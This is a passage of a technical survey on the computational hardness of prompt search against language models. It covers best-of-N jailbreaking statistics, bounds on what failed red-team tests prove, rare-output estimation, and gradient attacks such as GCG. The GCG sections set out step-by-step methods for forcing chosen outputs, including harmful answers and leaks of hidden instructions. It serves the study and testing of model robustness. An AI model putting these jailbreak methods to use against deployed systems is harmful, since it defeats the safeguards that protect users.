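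The number of combinations of truth values grows from eight for three variables to about 10³⁰ for 100, which is too many to try one by one. The transformer's size grows only polynomially with the formula's, so building it is quick. A fast prompt search would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and also every other problem in NP, since they all reduce to 3-SAT.

### Worst cases and trained models

These transformers were built only to encode formulas, with a separate vocabulary and set of weights for each formula, and were never trained on text. The theorem extends to any class of models that includes them or can imitate them at a similar size, but it doesn't show that finding a prompt for GPT-6 Astra is hard. NP-completeness describes how the work grows as problems get larger, whereas a model with fixed weights and a fixed context window has a finite number of prompts, which an exhaustive search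 could cover in a fixed, though very large, number of steps.

The result also concerns the worst case. If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time method solves every 3-SAT formula, but a method may still be fast on most of the formulas that people care about. For example, the SAT solvers that engineers use to check chip designs often handle formulas with many thousands of variables. Yu and colleagues add that their result applies to finding the best possible prompt, while most gradient-based methods stop at one that small changes no longer improve.

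Trained models may be much easier to search than specially built ones. *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs* (Rando and Vaiter, 2026) reports that a simple search guided by the loss often succeeded on four small models, though it needed more queries when the prompt's meaning did not help.

*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) had already proved similar results for transformers that accept or reject a text, as a spam filter does. Deciding whether such a model accepts any text of at most n tokens is NP-complete if the time allowed can grow with n. Without a length limit, no algorithm can decide this for every model. An algorithm can decide it for models that compute with fixed-size numbers, but not in polynomial time, even if P equals NP. These are also worst-case results about models designed for a proof.

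### One secret string

With black-box access, a search can be hopeless for a simpler reason. Suppose a model writes the target output after one secret string of n bits and writes "No" after every other string. A guess with all but one bit right gets the same "No" as a guess with every bit wrong, so each miss rules out one string and reveals nothing else. The searcher can do no better than try the strings in any order without repeats. The secret is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of tries is

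(1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ) / 2ⁿ = (2ⁿ + 1) / 2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + ½

Guessing a secret takes an average of 4.5 tries if it has three bits and 524,288.5 if it has 20 bits. A secret of three random tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 takes about 4 × 10¹⁵ tries on average, or roughly 500,000 years at 15,000 requests a minute.

*Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) gives this figure as the exact minimum for any method that learns only by testing candidates. This includes hill climbing and evolutionary algorithms, as *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) points out. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a secret string to prove a related bound for language models. It covers making a model generate text that obeys a rule, rather than finding a prompt, but the number of calls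 to the model can also double with every added bit.

These bounds count queries, whereas NP-completeness concerns computation, and a problem can be hard in one sense and easy in the other. One of Doerr's examples is equivalent to finding the largest group of guests at a party who all know one another, which is NP-hard. With 100 guests, however, 4,950 questions are enough to learn which pairs know each other. Finding the group then requires no more questions, though the computation may take a long time. Conversely, if a program stores its password in plain text, a black-box searcher may need billions of guesses, while someone who can read the program needs none.

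*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) explains that when encryption is secure, no efficient algorithm can guess better than chance. Cryptographic constructions can likewise give a model an input-output behavior that no efficient search would find. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves related limits on filters meant to detect adversarial prompts.

### What makes a search easy or hard

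The number of working prompts matters most when the searcher has no other information. If k out of N candidates work, finding one by trying them in random order without repeats takes (N + 1)/(k + 1) tries on average. For example, if a model with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens writes "meow" whenever a ten-token prompt contains "cat", about 1% of prompts work and a random search needs about 100 tries. If only one sequence of ten tokens produces "meow", the average is 5 × 10²⁹ tries.

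Graded feedback can make even a single solution easy to find, as with the lock whose dials click. Suppose that, after each guess at the 20-bit secret, the searcher learns how many bits are correct. They can then change one bit at a time and keep each change that raises the score. This takes at most 21 queries, compared with an average of 524,288.5 without this feedback. If the score instead gives the bits different values (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) and adds up the values of the correct ones, the searcher can tell from the total which bits are right and find the secret by the second guess.

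Botta and colleagues give an example in which the feedback comes during generation. A model picks zeros and ones at random, and the goal is a string of D zeros. If a checker judges only complete strings, reaching the goal takes 2ᴰ × D calls to the model on average. If the checker can reject each wrong digit as soon as it appears, the average is 2D calls. For 20 digits, that is about 21 million calls compared with 40.

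The token-forcing loss is also graded, but that does not guarantee an easy search. The problem in the 3-SAT construction is NP-complete even though the searcher can compute the loss of any prompt.

Whether a search succeeds also depends on how smoothly the loss changes from one prompt to the next. The count of correct bits is smooth because correcting any bit raises it by exactly one. Doerr describes a jagged version called Jump, in which strings very close to the secret, or to its exact opposite, score zero. Suppose strings with 18 or 19 correct bits out of 20 score zero. A search that changes one bit at a time and keeps only improvements then gets stuck at 17. It could reach the secret from there only by changing the three wrong bits at once, and there are 1,140 ways to choose three bits out of 20.

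Someone who knows about the gap can use it to find the wrong bits. When 17 bits are correct, changing a correct bit lowers the score to 16, while changing a wrong one lowers it to zero. Testing each of the 20 bits separately therefore shows which three are wrong. How hard it is to search a jagged loss depends partly on the search method.

A loss can also be so flat that many prompts do almost equally well. In *Why Is Prompting Hard?*, Wenliang, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) trained small models on sequences of coin flips, with prompts short enough to try them all. In one case, half the training sequences came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time and half from one that lands heads 70% of the time. The task was to make the model predict flips of the 70% coin. Ten heads in a row make that coin about 276,000 times as likely as the other, compared with about 340 times for seven heads in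 ten flips, which seems the more natural prompt. The best prompt therefore looks quite unlike the task.

But both prompts leave the model nearly certain, so their losses are close. When Wenliang and colleagues compared prompts on a limited sample of sequences, exhaustive search often picked one that was not the true best, and more data didn't always help. This matters little to someone who only wants good results, but it could easily mislead someone trying to learn why the winning prompt works.

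The smoothness of real prompt scores also varies from task to task. *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for prompt optimization with AI agents, turned 58 to 96 prompts per task into vectors and measured how far apart two prompts could be before their scores were no longer related. The distance was 0.66 for the FiNER task but only 0.17 to 0.18 for two others, so a good FiNER prompt is a better guide to where other good ones lie. The sample contained only prompts that were good enough for the search to keep. Distances between the vectors also largely reflect differences in meaning, so they are weak evidence about what happens when a search swaps single tokens and produces gibberish.

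## Random sampling and what a failed search shows

The simplest black-box search draws a prompt at random, checks the model's output and repeats until something works. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one success, this must be at most 0.05, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

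The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. If p is one in a million, the search needs about three million draws for a 95% chance of success. The average number of draws before a success is one million, but a search that stops there has a 37% chance of finding nothing.

### How p depends on the source of the prompts

The value of p depends on the model, the target, and how the searcher draws prompts. Suppose the target is the answer "Canberra". The question "What is the capital of Australia?" is about seven tokens long. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a uniform draw of seven tokens gives that question about once in 10³⁷ tries. Other strings would work too, but a uniform draw rarely contains even one relevant word. Among questions that people send to chatbots, perhaps one in 100,000 asks about Australia's capital. If the searcher starts from the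 question and varies the wording slightly, nearly every draw may work.

Varying one prompt gives the highest p, the chance that a single draw produces the target, but only if the searcher already has a prompt that nearly works. Sampling natural prompts works well for answers that people often ask for. If only gibberish produces the target, sampling natural prompts will never find it, but uniform sampling could, given enough time.

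Rewording a request can change p by many orders of magnitude. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, they estimated the probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the most effective rewrite. By the 3/p rule, the original wording needs 600 billion draws and the rewrite needs 2,000.

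For an exact string, p also shrinks with length. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* gives the example of a 50-token passage in which the model assigns each correct token a probability of 0.9. The whole passage then has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Even with the right prompt, it takes about 580 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing the passage. If the software samples only from the k most probable tokens and one token of the passage falls outside them, p is zero and more draws won't help.

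### Repeated attempts on many targets

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the success rate of jailbreaking grows with the number of attempts. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The researchers sent each model up to 10,000 randomly varied versions of each of 159 harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With varied versions, the share rose to 41% within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000.

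For most models, the results fitted the formula

−ln S(N) = a × N^(−b)

Here S(N) is the share of requests that succeed within N attempts, and a and b are constants that differ between models. This is a power law, so each tenfold increase in N divides −ln S(N) by the same factor. Hughes and colleagues tested it by fitting the constants to the first 1,000 text attempts and predicting the result at 10,000. The predictions were off by 4.4 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

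With 500 attempts, varying the prompt succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests as repeating the original wording, depending on the model. But when Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, only about 20% of the new answers were harmful. A success in such a search therefore shows that the prompt can produce a harmful answer, though it may not usually do so.

Resending an unchanged request enough times can also succeed. Angell and colleagues sent each of 313 harmful requests to several openly available models, once with greedy decoding and then 10,000 times at temperature one.

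| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures in the last column may be too high, because another model judged the answers, and the chance of at least one false flag grows with the number of answers. A judge that wrongly flags an average of one harmless answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Hughes and colleagues reduced this problem by checking the flagged answers by hand.

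The number of attempts also means little if the attempts are nearly identical, as when someone resends one prompt at temperature zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends reporting how many distinct responses the attempts produced.

### How exponential declines add up to a power law

If each attempt at a single target succeeds with probability p, the probability that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially as N grows. Hughes and colleagues found a much slower decline that followed a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that each request's failure rate did fall exponentially. The power law appears only in the average over requests, because some requests are far harder than others.

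For example, suppose p is one in ten for 512 of 1,023 targets, one in 100 for 256, one in 1,000 for 128, and so on, down to one in ten billion for a single target.

| Attempts per target | Expected number of targets not yet reached | Chance of not yet having reached one target with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 664 | 90% |
| 100 | 336 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 168 | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 83 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ |

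Each tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves the number of unreached targets, which is a power law with b of about 0.3. By 1,000 attempts, the search has almost certainly reached every target with a p of 1% or more, so the targets it still misses are harder ones. Ten times as many attempts reach the next group of targets, which is about half as large as the one before.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law requires this pattern. The share of targets with a success probability below x must shrink in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero. This also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the original data. The attack succeeded on every request within the allowed number of attempts, so the model had no group of very hard targets, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

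The spread of difficulty can also be used to predict success rates. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran three attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. They describe the values of p with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one. If F(n) is the share of targets that still fail after n attempts, then for large n and N

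F(N) ≈ F(n) × (n/N)^α

where α describes how many targets have a p close to zero. If 40% of targets still fail after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20% should fail after 1,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which assumes each request's true success rate equals its observed rate, was off by 12.04 points. It predicts too few successes because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack method can outperform another at one attempt but do worse at 15, so a ranking based on single attempts can mislead. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution but varies the number of attempts from problem to problem, to get more information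 from a fixed budget.

In all these formulas, the success rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, because they assume that no target has a p of exactly zero. If 5% of targets were impossible, success would level off at 95%, but 1,000 attempts can't distinguish a p of zero from a p of one in a billion. Hughes and colleagues suggest that their method may eventually succeed on any request, but their data can't confirm this extrapolation.

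### Changing one token at a time

Independent draws make no use of earlier failures. A random local search does, by using the token-forcing loss to compare prompts:

1. Start with a random prompt and compute its loss.
2. Pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one.
3. Keep the new token if the loss falls. Otherwise, put the old one back.
4. Repeat until the model produces the target or the budget runs out.

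This method requires the model's probabilities for the target tokens but no gradients. A prompt with a loss of 30 gives the target a probability of about 10⁻¹³, so a searcher who sees only the text would not notice that a swap had lowered the loss to 29. A searcher who sees the probabilities can keep that swap and build on it.

Like the bit-by-bit search on Doerr's Jump problem, this search can get stuck where no single change helps. The searcher can then restart from another random prompt or sometimes accept a change that raises the loss. A common rule accepts an increase of Δ in the loss with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a setting similar to the temperature in text generation. At T = 1, the search accepts an increase of 1 about 37% of the time and an increase of 5 about 0.7% of the time.

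*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses a related random walk to find prompts that make a small model output a rare token. The walk changes one prompt token at a time and is more likely to accept changes that raise the rare token's score, but it uses gradients to propose them.

### What a failed search rules out

The 3/p rule also gives an upper limit on p when a search fails. If n independent draws all fail, then p is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence, because a larger p would have led to at least one success in more than 95% of such searches. A million failures therefore put p below about three in a million. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to safety tests. If a test finds no harmful answers to 520 prompts, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.57%. If it finds none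 in 2,100, the limit is 0.14%.

A low upper limit on p still allows a huge number of working prompts. A vocabulary of 200,000 allows about 10⁵³ prompts of ten tokens. If one in 10¹² of them works, there are 10⁴¹ working prompts, but a million uniform draws have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding any. For a 95% chance of finding one, the searcher would need three trillion draws, or about 380 years at 15,000 requests a minute. After a million failures, the searcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 3 × 10⁴⁷ prompts work.

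The limit also applies only to the distribution the searcher sampled from. Kaur points out that a model could fail on a kind of prompt that users send all the time but the test almost never includes. A test that finds no failures would then place no limit on how often the model fails in use. Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. Kaur had no data on real attackers' prompts, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble those.

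Related prompts provide less information than independent ones. If prompts come in families of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, n prompts are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153, and the upper limit rises from 0.57% to about 2%. Kaur describes this as a rough correction.

Local search is an extreme case of dependent sampling. Each prompt differs from the last by one token, so a million steps of one search can't be treated as a million independent draws. Kaur counts a series of attempts as a single trial if each attempt depends on the results of earlier ones.

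Published test results often leave out the information needed for such calculations. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that a reported rate of 0% doesn't establish zero failures unless the developer also gives the number of attempts and how it rounded. In one Google report on Gemini, a challenge counts as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds, so the number of challenges isn't the number of independent trials.

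A failed search is more informative if the same method usually succeeds when a working prompt exists. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model already known to have the behavior. Suppose a search finds 90% of the prompts that researchers have planted in test models and never reports a false success. If someone initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a real target has a working prompt, a failed search should lower that estimate to about 9%. If the search finds only 1% of planted prompts, the estimate barely changes. The calculation assumes that real prompts are as easy to find as planted ones, which may not be true.

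### Estimating events too rare to observe

Some methods can estimate p even when ordinary sampling would almost certainly produce no successes. Wu and Hilton tested several on transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random prompt, such as strings of Spanish tokens or fragments of Python code, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They then chose target tokens that the model had output with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method had to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model.

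The most accurate methods used importance sampling, which draws prompts from a new distribution that makes the target more common and then corrects for the change. If D(x) is the original probability of drawing prompt x and Q(x) is the new one, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/n) × the sum of D(x)/Q(x) over the draws that succeed

If the new distribution draws a successful prompt 1,000 times as often as the original distribution does, that prompt counts as a thousandth of a success. One version adjusted the probability of each token separately and did better on the smaller models, while the random walk described above, which can account for combinations of tokens, did better on the larger ones.

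Importance sampling still has to find prompts that produce the target output. Another method avoids this by taking a set of internal states, splitting each into two parts, and combining every first part with every second part. From 65,536 states, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many of them would produce the target. It was less accurate than importance sampling, partly because it treats the two parts as independent.

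Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and targets. They point out that Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust the estimates before scoring them, which nobody could do in practice. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens, and the method that recombines states tended to overestimate.

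Their own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with many internal states, keeps those in which the target token is closest to having the highest score, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If a tenth of the states pass each round, nine rounds correspond to a probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those of the older method, but their errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu found that the older method did better when the scoring heavily penalized underestimates, because it usually overestimated.

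Sometimes we can only estimate p, because finding a working prompt is infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. If the inputs are long enough, some input almost certainly gives any chosen output, but no publicly known method can feasibly find it. We can still estimate p easily by treating the output as random, which gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷.

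In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions. They computed the probability that each request would produce one specific harmful sentence. Using the probabilities for 100 to 1,000 of these requests, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

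The forecast uses the ten highest probabilities in the test. It assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of requests, so it shrinks by the same fraction each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If it falls by a quarter, from 20 for 100 requests to 15 for 1,000, it would be 11.25 for 10,000 requests and about 8.4 for 100,000. The highest probability would therefore rise from about two in a billion at 100 requests to about two in 10,000 at 100,000.

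The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test results. The average error was still a factor of about 50.

Jones and colleagues used the probability of one fixed sentence because sampling enough full answers to each request would have taken a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues have since reduced the compute needed by using importance sampling. They alter a model's internal states so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights.

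Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test, and they assume that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. An attacker who improves a prompt step by step samples from a different one, so the worst prompt they find may be far more effective than forecast.

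## Gradient-guided search over tokens

Most of the swaps that a random local search tests don't help. In a 20-token prompt for a model with a vocabulary of 32,000, each position can take 31,999 other tokens, so there are about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Someone with white-box access can estimate the effect of each swap from a single gradient computation, then test only some of those that look best.

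### Estimating every swap at once

A gradient describes how the loss responds to very small changes in the input, but no token is a thousandth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers get around this by writing each token as a one-hot vector, a list of V numbers with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the table of the model's input vectors gives the token's own vector, so the model's output doesn't change. But the list can also hold other numbers, such as 0.999 for "cat" and 0.001 for "dog". The multiplication then gives a vector a thousandth of the way from the vector for "cat" to the vector for "dog", which the model can process even though no token corresponds to it. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to every number in the list.

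Let g(b) be the gradient for token b at some position. Replacing token a with token b takes a's number from 1 to 0 and b's from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

g(b) − g(a)

Suppose the current token is "cat", with a gradient of 0.5, and the gradients for "dog", "the" and "!" at the same position are −1.0, 0.2 and −0.3. The estimated changes are −1.5 for "dog", −0.3 for "the" and −0.8 for "!", so "dog" looks best.

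One forward pass through the model gives the loss, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every token at every position. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as twice the work of a forward pass. By that count, estimating all 640,000 swaps takes about as much compute as testing three of them.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate between the current token and its replacement, which is often badly wrong. For example, if input vectors are single numbers, the loss is (x − 1)², and the current token is at 0, then the loss there is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 0.9, the estimated change is −1.8 and the true change is −0.99. For a token at 3, the estimated change is −6, but the loss rises by 3. The estimate ranks the worse token first, so a careful searcher uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, then runs the model to compute their real losses.

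### From HotFlip to GCG

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this estimate to fool a program that reads news articles letter by letter and sorts them into four categories. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the South African township of Soweto moved it from world news to science and technology, with 95% confidence. To find longer series of changes, the researchers kept several partly altered texts at each step and continued from the best ones. Changing at most 10% of the characters fooled the program on more than 90% of the articles, counting only mistakes it made with at least 90% confidence.

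*AutoPrompt* (2020) used the same kind of gradient to search for prompts for masked language models, which fill in blanks in a text instead of continuing it. At each step, the method picks one position in the prompt and tests replacements only there. The resulting prompts outperformed handwritten ones on a variety of tasks.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, which tests replacements at all positions in every step. It works as follows:

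1. Start with any prompt and compute the gradient of the token-forcing loss for every token at every position.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradients.
3. Make B copies of the prompt. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on all B copies to compute their actual losses.
5. Continue from the copy with the lowest loss, and go back to step 1 until the budget runs out.

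The new prompt replaces the old one even if its loss is higher, so the search can sometimes move on from a prompt that no tested swap improves.

GCG's seemingly minor change to AutoPrompt made a large difference. Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna, an open chat model, produce 100 exact strings. With the same number of tests per step, GCG succeeded on 88 and AutoPrompt on 25. AutoPrompt probably did worse partly because it wastes a whole step whenever it picks a position that already holds a good token.

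GCG usually shortlists k = 256 tokens for each position and tests B = 512 swaps per step. *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024) uses these values and runs the search for 500 to 3,000 steps, mostly on Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For a 20-token prompt, the shortlists contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests about a tenth of them. A 500-step search therefore makes 500 × 512 = 256,000 tests. There are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible 20-token prompts, so the search tries roughly one in 5 × 10⁸⁴ of them. Testing all single-token swaps of one prompt would take 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 tests, more than twice as many as the whole search.

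### Continuous relaxations

Another approach, called continuous relaxation, lets each position hold a mixture of tokens for most of the search. If the mixture is 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", the model receives the weighted average of their vectors. Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all the mixtures at once. At the end, the search has to replace each mixture with a single token.

The method tends to fail at that last step. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both work as prompts, and the search ends with a mixture of "New" and "Los" at the first position and of "York" and "Angeles" at the second. Choosing the token with the largest share at each position separately can give "New Angeles", which may not work. The best vectors may also be far from any token's vector, in which case the nearest token can have quite a different effect.

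Several methods try to keep the search close to real tokens. PEZ rounds the vectors to the nearest tokens at every step, computes the gradient at the rounded vectors, and applies it to the unrounded ones. GBDA draws random tokens from the mixtures in a way that still allows gradients. In the test by Zou and colleagues, neither method found a prompt that produced any of the 100 strings.

ADC, a method from 2024, gradually reduces the number of tokens that can be mixed at each position. The limit is about 2ʷ, where w is a running average of how many target tokens the model still gets wrong. A position can mix 1,024 tokens when w is ten, eight when w is three, and only one when w is zero. This lets the search move freely early on and leaves little to round by the time it succeeds.

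### Soft and hard prompts with the same target

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, compared soft and hard prompts on a harmless target, getting a model to answer English questions in German. Akar first computed the average difference between a model's internal states on German texts and on their English counterparts. Adding this difference, known as a steering vector, to the model's states makes it answer in German. The search aimed to reproduce the resulting states rather than particular German words. It looked for a suffix, a string placed after the question, that would produce those states without adding the vector.

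Both kinds of suffix had 20 positions. For hard suffixes, Akar ran GCG with its usual settings for 250 steps, but replaced the token-forcing loss with the squared distance from the desired states. For soft suffixes, Akar minimized the same distance with 150 steps of gradient descent. The table shows how many of 30 questions the models answered in German. The strength is the number Akar multiplied the steering vector by.

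| Model | Strength | Hard suffix | Soft suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1 | 53% | 97% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1 | 80% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 | 87% | 93% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 2 | 97% | 70% |

At strength 1, restricting the search to real tokens clearly made it less successful. At strength 2, the soft suffix did worse than the hard suffix on Qwen3 because the model often gave an empty answer. Akar suggests that the vector was too strong and pushed the states to extreme values. The hard suffix may have done better because it could not match those states as closely. Getting closer to the target states therefore did not always improve what the model wrote.

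Akar also replaced each vector in the soft suffixes with the nearest token's vector. None of the resulting strings produced any German answers.

The choice of loss also mattered. When Akar ran ordinary GCG with the German for "Here is my answer in German:" as the target output, 37% of Gemma's answers and 83% of Qwen's were in German. With the search that matched internal states at strength 2, the figures were 87% and 97%. Akar tried only one target sentence, and another might have worked better.

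### Forcing ten random tokens

These experiments use targets that the model might produce anyway or that have a simple description. The *Claudini* experiment with ten random target tokens and 15-token prompts tests more directly whether search can reach an arbitrary output. The prompt has no other text around it, and each search is limited to 10¹⁷ operations. On a model with 7 billion parameters, that allows roughly 290,000 tests, or about 550 steps of GCG. The chip in the earlier estimates would finish each search in under two minutes.

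The researchers ran 33 earlier methods on five models. They tuned the settings of 25 of these methods with an automatic optimizer, giving each method 100 trials. AI agents read the code and results of the earlier methods and wrote new methods. The main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, made about 100 attempts, working first on Qwen 2.5 7B, then Llama 2 7B, then Gemma 7B. The final comparison used new targets and included two models the agent had not worked on, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B.

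| Method | Qwen 2.5 | Llama 2 | Gemma 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRS (random search without gradients) | 12.03 | 9.82 | 17.45 | 12.74 | 9.62 | 12.33 |
| PEZ | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| AutoPrompt | 11.67 | 7.55 | 13.87 | 6.47 | 6.66 | 9.24 |
| ADC | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GCG | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
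| GCG, tuned | 5.32 | 3.05 | 3.55 | 1.68 | 2.72 | 3.26 |
| I-GCG-LSGM (best untuned method) | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
| I-GCG, tuned (best tuned method) | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| Version 82 by Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

The numbers are losses, apparently averaged over the ten target tokens. If Llama 2 gave all 32,000 tokens the same probability, the loss would be 10.4 per token, or 104 for the whole target. Even the weakest method in the experiment had a loss of only 14.6 on this model.

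*Claudini* ranks the methods by loss and does not count exact matches, but the losses show roughly how close the searches came. GCG's average loss of 4.43 corresponds to a typical probability of about 1.2% for each target token, so most of its searches probably ended far from the target. Version 82's loss of 0.27 on Qwen corresponds to about 76% per token, or 7% for all ten together. Only an average loss below 0.069 would guarantee that greedy decoding produces the target. The results varied widely between targets, so the search probably reached some of them exactly and missed others.

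The large gap between GCG and the random search suggests that gradients help, since both had the same budget and the random search could use all of it for tests. But which method works best depends on the model. On Llama 2, the new method did worse than untuned GCG, and tuned GCG had the lowest loss. On Gemma 2 2B, ordinary ADC did best.

Most of the agents' progress came from combining earlier methods and adjusting their settings. Version 82 is a form of ADC that uses a technique from I-GCG to weaken the part of the gradient passing through the model's normalization layers. Another agent, Kimi K2.6, independently found the same combination and did about as well on Qwen. Claude Opus 4.6's best loss on the five practice targets was 0.12 when it started with the whole collection of methods and 2.12 when it started with only GCG.

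In all these searches, a prompt that produces the target almost certainly existed, since 15 tokens leave room for a request to repeat the target. Only the agent running GPT-5.5 found this strategy. Within eight attempts, it noticed that it could put the target into the starting prompt and let the search adjust the rest. The resulting method had an average loss of 0.04 on new targets for Qwen, far lower than any other method. At that loss, the whole target has a probability of about 67%.

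The researchers told the agent to drop this strategy and left it out of the main comparison because it gives the search a better starting point without improving the algorithm. That makes sense for developing search methods, but for someone who wants the chosen output, it was the best solution, and none of the 33 earlier methods or 2,500 tuning trials came close.

A likely reason is that a repeat prompt works only once most of it is in place. Adding one target token to 14 random ones may not lower the loss at all, so a search that judges swaps one at a time has little to guide it toward such a prompt. A person who knows that chat models can repeat text can write the whole prompt at once.

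### The range of outputs

Searches with less arbitrary targets have made models do many things. Geiping and colleagues used GCG mainly on Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with extensive safety training. They used 256 prompt tokens to make it answer with a fixed 15-digit number in all 50 samples. Other searches found prompts that made it state false facts, give a particular web address, reveal its hidden instructions, promise a refund against the seller's rules, or end the conversation immediately. One prompt raised the average length of its answers from 128 tokens to 6,019.

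They also restricted which tokens the search could use. Prompts made only of Chinese characters, or only of symbols and digits, could still control English answers. The searches were less successful with much smaller sets, such as 64 tokens that print nothing visible. But 64 tokens allow about 10⁴⁶² prompts of length 256, so a working prompt may exist even where the search failed to find one.

Geiping and colleagues conclude that developers should treat any output a model generates from user input as insecure. Their experiments support this for the models they tested, but they chose the target outputs themselves instead of sampling randomly from all possible outputs. The *Claudini* losses better indicate how search performs on such a random sample, and they show much weaker results.

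### Local minima and misleading gradients

GCG can stop making progress for two reasons. The prompt may be at a local minimum, where no single swap lowers the loss, although changing two or three tokens together would. Or a helpful swap may exist, but the search never tests it because the gradient estimate ranks it too low to make the shortlist.

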